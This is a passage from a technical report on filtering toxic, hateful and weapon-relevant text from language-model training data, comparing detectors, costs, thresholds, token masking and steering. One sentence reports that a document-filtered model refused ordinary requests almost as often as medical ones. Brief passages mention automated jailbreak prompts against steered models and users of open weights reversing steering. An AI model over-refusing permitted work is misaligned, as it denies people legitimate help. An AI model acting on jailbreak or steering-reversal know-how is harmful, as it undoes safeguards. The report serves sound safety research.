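But it also removes a lot of harmless text. In the test described earlier, human evaluators judged only 9% of the documents marked for deletion to be harmful, though that is about 14 times the rate among the documents marked for keeping. If the documents marked for deletion were the top-scoring tenth of the corpus, as the test's description suggests, the method caught roughly 61% of the harmful ones. The final threshold removed a smaller share of the corpus, so precision may have been better in practice.

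The method can wrongly flag an article that criticises white supremacists, because the article uses much of their vocabulary, which can make their slogans more likely as a continuation. It scores only an excerpt from the start of each page, so it misses abuse further down. Phrases about politics worked better than those about sexism or homophobia, possibly because the corpus contained so much news. The method also takes a fair amount of computation, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters has to score every phrase against every document. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right text.

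### A large model as judge

The most expensive option is to give a large language model the labelling guide and ask it to classify each page. Mendu and colleagues wrote such a prompt for GPT-4o, with definitions, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages in their expert-labelled set, compared with 51% for Perspective, and its precision was slightly better.

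The same prompt did much worse with other models, with a recall of 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had refined the wording on GPT-4o, which probably explains part of the gap. These models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better, but a developer who switches models should test the prompt again.

Mendu and colleagues also compared several detectors on a public test set from OpenAI, with 522 harmful texts and 1,158 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate in the last column is calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

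| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 29% |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 21% |
| GPT-4o with the prompt | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 16% |

Perspective and Llama Guard have the same F1 but make different mistakes. Perspective misses almost half of the harmful texts, while Llama Guard flags more than a quarter of the harmless ones as harmful. A chatbot operator might prefer Llama Guard, but over a whole corpus its false alarms could far outnumber the harmful pages.

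The false-alarm rates should be much lower on ordinary web pages, most of which don't involve any of these harms. GPT-4o marked only 2.1% of C4 as toxic, so its false-alarm rate there cannot be much above 2%. However, in the worked example, a 2% false-alarm rate meant that four out of five removals were wrong.

### How far the detectors agree

In a June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran seven detectors on about 300,000 Common Crawl sentences from documents that mentioned people's gender or origin. Four were filters for training data: C4's word list, the list of slurs, Dolma's fastText classifier and HateBERT. The other three were guardrail models of about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

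The guardrails agreed more with C4's sexual-word list than with any other filter. Cohen's kappa was 0.50 for both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.25 for Llama Guard. Agreement with the other three filters was weak, even though two of them are trained classifiers.

Despite their size, the guardrails may still react strongly to individual words. Another possible explanation is that sexual words often indicate sexual content, which guardrails are supposed to mark. Kappa is also limited by how often each detector marks anything. The slur list marked far fewer sentences than the sexual-word list, so it could not have agreed closely with a guardrail that marked many.

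The guardrails did not agree very well with one another either. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and those two. They use different definitions of harm, and Llama Guard's puts a lot of weight on privacy and intellectual property.

The differences are clearest in the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters. Each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters are designed to detect. One advertisement for cannabis sweets passed every filter, although Llama Guard and MD-Judge labelled it unsafe and Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial.

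A difference in scope does not explain MD-Judge's results as easily. It marked 2,948 of the sentences for "representation and toxicity", which three of the four filters are meant to cover. But some of these sentences may be harmless. In a sample with many disputed cases, the study's two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails marked, which is a good reason not to treat a guardrail's verdict as the truth.

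### Testing a detector on the target corpus

Since published scores transfer poorly, a developer should test candidate detectors on pages from the actual corpus. Precision is fairly easy to estimate. If people label a random sample of 200 pages the detector marked, the estimate should usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure.

Recall is much harder to estimate. In the worked example, the detector keeps more than 9.7 million pages, of which 6,000, or about one in 1,600, are harmful. Someone could read 1,000 of the kept pages at random and find no harmful ones. A more practical method is to run a second detector of a different kind over the kept pages and have people check the ones it marks. This will find some of the missed pages, but not those that both detectors miss, so it will overestimate recall.

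## Running the filter over a web-scale corpus

A detector that works well on a few hundred test pages must also be able to process billions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules about things like length and repetition cut these to 38.7 billion. Reading the remaining documents at one per minute, without stopping, would take a person more than 70,000 years.

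Software can check texts faster than people can, but checking them carefully is still expensive. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to select text suitable for primary-school children from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their most thorough method used Google's Gemini Flash to judge each text several times with different prompts, which cost $0.0066 per text in total. Applying it to all 6.95 billion texts would have cost about $46 million. By comparison, training their final model took only 100 hours on eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

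A small model that gives short answers can process an entire web-scale corpus. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens annotated by a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Cutting the model's average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it about ten times faster. But small models tend to be worse at the hardest judgements, such as telling a report of hate speech from an endorsement. Developers therefore often run a quick test on the whole corpus and a more careful one on a small part of it.

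### Cheap tests first

One way to chain filters is to have each filter remove the pages it marks and pass on the rest. The order then affects only the cost, so cheap tests should go first. The Olmo 3 pipeline began by checking web addresses for banned words. Its developers note that the test for English text is the slowest, so running it last saves money. The simple rules cost them about $11,300.

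In the other arrangement, a cheap test marks suspicious pages and a better detector rereads only those. The filter removes a page only if both mark it. Suppose there are *N* pages, the first test costs c₁ per page and marks a share *f* of them, and the second costs c₂ per page:

total cost = N × (c₁ + f × c₂)

Suppose the corpus has 10 billion pages averaging 1,000 tokens, and the second detector is a language model. The model reads each page with a 2,000-token labelling guide and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. *SHIELD* (May 2026), a paper on removing personal details from medical notes, puts the lowest prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.15 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written. At those prices, each page costs $0.00045 to read and $0.00025 to answer, or $0.0007 in all, and the whole corpus costs $7 million.

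If a word list first narrows the corpus to 8.4% of its pages, running the judge costs about $590,000. The word list adds very little to that cost, given what the Olmo team paid to run simple rules over 25 times as many documents.

### What the first stage misses

The saving has a price, because the judge never sees a harmful page that the first test failed to mark. If the first stage has recall r₁ and the second finds a share r₂ of the harmful pages it receives, then:

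overall recall = r₁ × r₂

The table continues the example, assuming that 0.6% of the pages (60 million) are harmful and that the judge identifies 90% of the harmful pages it reads.

| First stage | Pages the judge reads | Cost of the judge | Harmful pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $7.0 million | 54.0 million |
| Word list with 98% recall | 8.4% | $0.59 million | 52.9 million |
| Word list with 60% recall | 8.4% | $0.59 million | 32.4 million |
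| Cheap classifier with 90% recall | 20% | $1.4 million | 48.6 million |

With the weaker word list, 24 million harmful pages never reach the judge, so improving the judge cannot recover them. This is a serious problem for hate speech, since polite propaganda contains few words that a list could catch. A classifier that needs little compute and has a low threshold is probably a better first stage there, even though it sends more pages to the judge.

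A developer can check for such losses by running the judge on a random sample of the pages that the first stage passed. In the third row, judging 20,000 of those pages would cost $14. About 52 of them would be harmful, and the judge would find about 47 of these. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would also flag about 400 harmless pages, which people would have to sort out by hand.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes this problem in a search for factual pages to keep. Yandex looked for web pages that helped a model answer test questions, and found that its own filters had discarded 24% of them and that another 41% had never entered the raw corpus. An 8-billion-parameter classifier was better at selecting pages, but running it on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex instead set its early filters,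 which use less compute, to let through almost anything plausible, so that the large classifier had to process only about 5% of the corpus. This kept about 95% of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the compute.

A second stage can also keep a filter from deleting harmless text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more, the cut-off for harmful text. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then rescored a sample. It gave a lower score to 85% of the sampled documents that had scored exactly 3, which would put them below the cut-off.

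### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a two-stage filter meant to stop a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The corpus had about 410 million web documents for the main part of training and 89 million documents, with a larger share of science, for a shorter final phase.

The first stage screened documents against a list of technical terms. To build the list, the researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from a set of 15,231 scientific papers representing the unwanted knowledge. They then used the model to check that each term was relevant on its own, and dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document went to the second stage only if it contained at least two of these terms, so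 a news story that named one virus would normally stay in the corpus without further review.

The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. Since nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled.

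The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% in the final-phase corpus. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document without using the classifier. With the classifier at a very strict threshold of 0.0105, they removed 4.96% of the final-phase documents. At a threshold of 0.5, they removed 2.02% of the final-phase documents and 0.94% of the main corpus, leaving nearly nine in ten of the main corpus's flagged documents in place.

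Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computation needed for training, and using the classifier only in the final phase added 0.61%. Preparing the classifier accounted for about 70% of the larger figure, and most of that went to generating example documents. Running the classifier on the flagged text took about 0.25% of the training computation. If flagged documents are of average length, running it on every document would have taken nearly 3%. The word list therefore greatly reduced the computation needed to run the classifier, but a developer with a classifier this small could do without the list.

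The word list had a recall of 98% in the researchers' tests, but those tests are weak evidence of its recall on ordinary web pages. One test set consisted of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The other also included web documents, but only ones the list had already flagged, so it could not reveal web pages the list had missed. Precision was 58% on the first set and 44% on the second. Unwanted documents made up more than a third of the second set, so precision on the raw corpus was probably far lower.

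The filtering left the models much weaker on the target subject. Biology suits this method because its technical terms are distinctive. A list for hate speech would have to include words that also appear in news reports, novels and the writing of the people under attack.

### Removing pages, sentences or tokens

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, as C4's makers did. This method is simple and leaves no fragments, but one bad sentence of 20 tokens can cause the filter to discard 980 harmless tokens on the same page.

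Deleting only the marked sentences, as the Dolma filter does, keeps most of the page but can remove context that the remaining text needs. If a filter deletes a racist claim from a discussion and keeps the reply, the model trains on a rebuttal without the claim it answers. In a history of segregation, the filter might remove the quotations and leave the commentary on them.

Filtering tokens is more precise still. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to score each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. They then treated the marked tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads a marked token but does not learn to predict it. In terms of the training loss:

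loss = −Σ mᵢ × log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position *i*, and mᵢ is 0 if the classifier marked that token and 1 if it did not. The other method, removal, also replaces the marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the marked tokens in its input. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

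### How well token filtering works

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related knowledge, especially biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. At 521 million parameters, they compared token and document filters that removed 3% to 50% of the tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filters raised loss on biology papers less than document filters did.

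The effect grew with model size. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation; with document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to around the level of guessing, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside medicine and biology.

Token removal was also harder to reverse than unlearning, a procedure meant to erase knowledge after training. When the researchers trained the largest models further on medical text, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

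The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed weaker signs of medical content. They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text.

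When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier by catching more unwanted text, but it also removes more useful text, and the model has to be large enough to learn from what is left. Coarse labels did less damage than random errors. When a language model labelled whole sentences or documents and every token received that label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the gap widened in larger models.

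These results may not carry over to toxicity. A medical term is a fairly good sign of medical knowledge, but no single word in "immigrants are criminals by nature" is the problem. A token filter would have to mark the whole claim, which makes it much like a sentence filter. Filtered models could also tell medicine from other subjects but were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. Similarly, a model that never learned to predict abusive language might recognise it in general but struggle to tell a threat from an insult, a distinction that a moderation tool has to make.

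One attraction of loss masking for hate speech is that a model could read a slur and learn to predict the reply that objects to it, without learning to produce the slur. This would avoid a problem with sentence deletion, which leaves such replies in the corpus without the text they object to.

### Long documents

Filters that remove whole documents remove long ones more often. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score the Pile and a version of C4 made without the word list. Documents rated highly toxic were 2.5 times longer than average in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. Books may be part of the reason, since they had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, but they also scored well for quality. As with C4's word list, a toxicity filter can therefore remove a larger share of the text than of the documents,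 including some of the best writing.

The way detectors handle long texts can add to the problem. Like Mendu and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into pieces, and they removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold. If the detector wrongly marks a share *p* of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance of losing a harmless document with *n* pieces is:

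1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter removes every document that has a marked piece, one error can remove a harmless book. ModernBERT reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so it splits a novel of 100,000 tokens into 13 pieces. With an error rate of 1% per piece, the chance of wrongly removing the novel is 12%. A detector limited to 1,024 tokens needs 98 pieces, which raises the chance to 63%. Errors within one book tend to cluster, so the real figures should be lower, but the risk still grows with length. A developer can instead remove only the marked pieces, or require several marked pieces before removing the document, though the second rule would miss a long page with a single serious threat.

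### Languages and duplicates

Many languages have no well-tested detector, and even word lists vary greatly in length. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, searched a multilingual corpus for slurs and other abusive terms, using 75 terms in French, 53 in German and 24 in Italian.

Such gaps matter more in a staged filter. A language model may classify Italian text well, but if a short Italian word list determines which pages it receives, most of the abuse will get past the filter. Developers should therefore measure the first stage's recall separately for each language. If a language has no usable test that runs with little compute, they could send a larger share of its pages straight to the model. The extra compute may be manageable because such languages often make up a small part of the corpus.

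A small trial can also hide the problem of duplicates, because the expected share of duplicate documents rises with the size of the sample (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026). Scoring every copy wastes money. In the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* corpus, high-quality documents were deliberately repeated two to seven times, so the researchers scored each unique document once within each portion of the data and copied the score to its repeats.

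If a score is copied to every duplicate of a text, any mistake in it is copied too, so when the detector misses a piece of propaganda that appears on 500 sites, all 500 copies stay in the corpus. It makes sense to have people check the most duplicated texts first, since each correction then fixes many pages. Near-duplicates need extra care because a different headline or footer can push one copy over the threshold and leave another just below it.

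### Searching the finished corpus

After filtering, a developer may want to know whether a certain slur, slogan or home address is still in the corpus. Reading trillions of tokens for each question would take far too long. An index avoids this by listing, for each word, the documents that contain it and where it appears in them.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues used the search program Elasticsearch to index about 1.5 terabytes of text that the Swiss AI project had filtered for training. The text was in German, French and Italian, with a small amount of Swiss German. The 634 gigabytes of German took nearly eight hours to index. The French part was smaller but took about 15 hours because the researchers had divided its index into too few pieces. The three large indexes took up about 60% as much space as the original data.

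Searches for single words or exact phrases took less than 0.2 seconds on average. Fuzzy searches, which also find misspellings, took about 3.5 seconds for German. They help find slurs that writers misspell to get past filters, but they also return unrelated words with similar spellings.

Some of the matching pages were harmless, so the number of matches is not the number of harmful pages. A search for "halt die Fresse", a rude German phrase for "shut up", returned a translation page, a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. The researchers also searched part of an English corpus for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included pages that promoted the claim, but also a parenting site that rejected it and a report of court rulings against it.

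An index therefore works best for finding pages that a person or a better detector will then read. It can find a known slogan that the filter missed, or every copy of a page that somebody has asked the developer to remove. It won't find propaganda whose wording nobody thought to search for. Developers should run these searches before training starts, while deleting a page is still easy.

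## Setting how strict the filter is: what is gained and what is lost

Once a detector has scored every document, the developer has to choose a score threshold for removing documents. Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, compared models trained on the same text filtered at different thresholds. In both, stricter filtering made the model less abusive but worse at other things, including recognising abuse. According to a third study, from 2025, some toxic text is worth keeping because it makes the model easier to correct later.

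### Three thresholds on C4

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version for as many steps as their unfiltered model. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples. The last two columns give the loss on C4 documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 (mild) and at 0.5 or above (toxic).

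| Threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt | Loss, mild text | Loss, toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The loosest of the three filters removed 15% of the documents and achieved about half of the total reduction in toxicity after toxic prompts. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35% of the corpus for a smaller gain. Unprompted toxicity rose slightly between 0.2 and 0.1, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

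Perspective both selected the documents to remove and scored the output, so these figures could overstate the filter's effect, although human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

Overall, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted C4 about as well as a model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 34.9%, down from 50.1% without filtering. Its writing was still about as grammatical and comprehensible, so a developer who only read samples could miss the decline.

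The filtered model still did better than the small model on mild text, with a loss of 2.47 against 2.55, but it did much worse on toxic text, with a loss of 3.52 against 2.91. The strictest filter multiplied perplexity on toxic text by about two and a half.

Some of the increase in loss is intended, since a model that assigns insults a low probability will write fewer of them. But filtering also makes the model's internal representations less useful for detecting toxicity. The F1 of a toxicity classifier trained on them fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

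Welbl and colleagues also tested filtering the output. A model trained on unfiltered data wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one. This cut the figure for toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.31, lower than with the strictest data filter alone. Combining output filtering with the 0.2 data filter lowered the figure to 0.16, and combining it with the 0.05 filter lowered it to 0.08. A developer who controls the finished system can therefore use a fairly loose data filter together with an output filter.

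### A wider range of filters

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. For the toxicity experiments, they filtered the Pile and a version of C4 without its word-list filter, using toxicity scores from Perspective. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

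The table gives their results for C4. The toxic-prompt column shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic. The last three columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic prompt | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92% | 88% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| No filter | 100% | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
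| 0.95 | 98% | 84% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 71% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 65% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The toxic output column combines results for toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts and prompts that mention gender, race or religion. For the last two columns, the researchers trained each model further on examples of the task before testing it, so the losses in those columns are those that remain after direct training on the skill.

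As the filter's threshold is lowered, making it stricter, the model's ability to recognise hateful posts declines slowly until 0.5 and then drops sharply. Nearly all of that drop comes from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless posts designed to fool classifiers. Between 0.5 and 0.3, the score on its hardest set fell from 81.9 to 75.6, while scores on the other two datasets barely changed. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. A developer who tested only on easier examples could conclude that strict filtering does not weaken recognition.

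C4's word list did worse than Perspective. It kept 79% of the data and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 kept slightly less data and reduced toxic output by 35.0%, with the same loss of recognition. Removing a whole source can also do worse than Perspective. Leaving the books out of the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. A Perspective threshold of 0.9 on the same corpus removed less text, yet reduced toxic output by 9.2% and recognition by only 0.9%.

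### The same threshold on different corpora

A threshold is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how much text it removed. Both studies filtered a version of C4 with Perspective, but Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of documents at 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept 86% at 0.7. The word list explains only part of this difference, since it removed about 8% of C4's pages. The teams may also have handled long documents differently or used different versions of Perspective.

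The two studies' results are much closer when compared at similar amounts of text kept. When filtering kept roughly 60% of the text, the chance of toxic output after a toxic prompt was 0.56 in one study and 0.55 in the other. When it kept about 85%, the chances were 0.63 and 0.71, respectively.

But even the share of data kept does not reliably predict how much a filter will reduce toxicity on a different corpus. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.3 kept 60% of the data, almost the same as on C4, yet it reduced toxic output by only 31%. After toxic prompts, the Pile model still produced something toxic 79% of the time. Developers should train small trial models on their own corpus before choosing a threshold.

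### Quality filters and the effect of having less text

Many developers also use a quality filter. Longpre and colleagues tested one that keeps web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites. The filter improved question answering but increased toxic output by 7% to 11%. Removing the highest-quality pages instead also increased toxic output, by about 10%, so the effect is hard to explain. One possible reason is that text resembling books includes more strong language and erotic scenes. A developer who applies a quality filter after choosing a toxicity threshold should measure toxic output again.

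The quality filter also helps with a problem in both studies. A stricter filter leaves a smaller corpus, so a model might do worse because it has seen less varied text rather than because it has missed toxic text in particular. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this for their question-answering results. Both teams kept the length of training fixed, but the filtered models had fewer different documents to learn from.

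The losses depend on which documents a filter removes as well as how many. A quality filter that kept 73% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% made it 2.0% worse. This comparison doesn't show how much of the 2.0% loss comes from removing toxic text, because the quality filter removed a lot of text that was probably of little use. A cleaner test would compare each filtered model with one trained on a random sample of C4 the same size as the filtered data.

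The inverse filter is more informative about recognition. It made the corpus smaller and improved the model's recognition of toxicity more than any other toxicity filter. The strictest quality filter improved recognition slightly more, by 1.8%, so a larger share of toxic text is not the only way to get this benefit. These effects are small and appear to come from single training runs.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

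Longpre and colleagues suggest that, during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity, because other methods can reduce its toxic output later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, arguing that a model trained on more toxic text can end up less toxic because these later methods work better on it.

Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. As it processes a text, the model turns it into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Toxicity is linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide the points for toxic texts from those for harmless ones. To test this, researchers train a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

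probe score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The probe classifies the text as toxic if the score is above zero. Higher probe accuracy means the model separates the two kinds of text more clearly.

Steering uses the same geometry to change what the model writes. In simplified form, the program shifts the model's internal numbers away from toxicity at each step:

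h′ = h − αv

The vector *v* has length 1 and points towards toxicity, and α sets how far to move. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity is close to the one for religion, for example, steering away from toxicity also disrupts what the model writes about religion. Li and colleagues measure this overlap, or entanglement, as the largest value of |v · u| for any other concept's direction *u*. It is 0 if all the other directions are at right angles to *v*, and 1 if one of them lies along the same line.

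The first experiment used a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped heavily with another pattern's. Adding more examples of it reduced the overlap towards the average for the other patterns. The researchers expected toxicity to behave the same way, since a filtered corpus contains few examples of it.

### Mixing 4chan into C4

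To test the idea on a real language model, the researchers trained models with the same design as OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. They trained two models on each mixture, using 20 to 26 billion tokens per model.

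Probes were more accurate on the model trained on 25% 4chan text than on the one trained on none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the probes reached high accuracy on more parts of the model. That matters because the researchers steered only the 30 parts where the probes were most accurate.

The next table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text, the share that gave the best results after steering. The two toxicity columns show Perspective scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) and RealToxicityPrompts (openings of web texts). The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

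| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

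Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both tests, at almost the same loss.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model, so comparing the two at the same steering strength becomes misleading as the strength increases. Comparing rows with a similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still much better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The researchers had also trained probes on ToxiGen, which may have favoured the steered model. The 4chan model's advantage is therefore convincing with light steering but doubtful with heavy steering.

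The result also holds for direct preference optimization, a common form of post-training on pairs of better and worse responses. After this training, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10% 4chan model scored 27.5, with nearly the same loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 29.7 and 13.0. After training on good examples alone, their ToxiGen scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to extract harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test used only 200 prompts, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

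### How far the result carries

The experiment tested adding text from 4chan, an extreme forum, to a corpus that a word list had already filtered. Raw web text already contains some abuse, so a developer using it may not need to add more. Beyond 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained better than the C4 model. The best proportion could be quite different for a current model trained on trillions of tokens, where even a tiny fraction amounts to many examples.

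Welbl and colleagues' results also point the other way. They applied PPLM, an older steering method, to models trained with and without the strictest data filter. After toxic prompts, the steered model produced something toxic in 76% of cases without the filter and 37% with it. If filtering made the model harder to steer, the effect was evidently too small to cancel the filter's advantage. However, PPLM was fairly weak, and a stronger method might have made the unfiltered model the less toxic of the two.

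No one seems to have directly replicated Li and colleagues' experiment on a much larger model. The closest follow-up is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. But the other models trained on harmful text that had been rewritten with warnings or marked with a tag, rather than on raw harmful text. They also trained on examples of refusals, which alone could explain why they were safer.

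That study also shows that a model with a clearer internal separation between safe and harmful text is not necessarily safer. Probes separated the two best when the tagged text was present from the start of training. With ordinary sampling, though, the safest models started training on safe text and were given the altered text 20% or 60% of the way through. Including the tagged text from the start helped only when the researchers used the tags during generation to discard risky continuations.

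The order of the text may matter in other ways. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ended the pretraining of some 1-billion-parameter models with harmful scenarios accompanied by criticism, and that of others with ordinary web text. The first group was no more likely to refuse harmful requests at the start of post-training, but preference training reduced its refusals by 24 percentage points, compared with 32 for the second group. This advantage disappeared when the same material came earlier in pretraining. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) similarly found that models refused more selectively when they retained more knowledge of a dangerous subject.

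Post-training may not undo all the effects of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that the differences produced by text about AI lasted through post-training and a further 728 million tokens of training on harmless tasks.

Releasing the model's parameters adds another risk, because users can switch steering off, which leaves them with the more toxic of Li and colleagues' two models. They could also reverse the steering. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a paper on steering, acknowledges that the same technique could make a model more toxic.

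### Keeping toxic text without training the model to write it

Loss masking, which lets a model read marked text without learning to predict it, is one way to avoid some of this trade-off. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried it on toxic text in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo-1B's training data with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter.

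With ordinary training on these documents, the model became better at recognising toxicity but also produced much more of it. With masking, it became even better at recognition, and its output was only slightly more toxic than the original model's. Adding only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic text rather than the informal style. The pattern remained after a short round of instruction training. The researchers changed only the final stage of pretraining, so the effect of masking from the start of pretraining is still unclear.

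Masking also allows a much stricter threshold than deletion. Wang and colleagues masked every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, which covered more than half of the added text. Deleting those sentences would have been very wasteful, but masked sentences still give the model context. When they instead penalised the model for predicting toxic sentences, they used a threshold of 0.99 because false positives did more damage. Even so, the penalised model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens to a text after the detector flags it.

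### Choosing a threshold for two products

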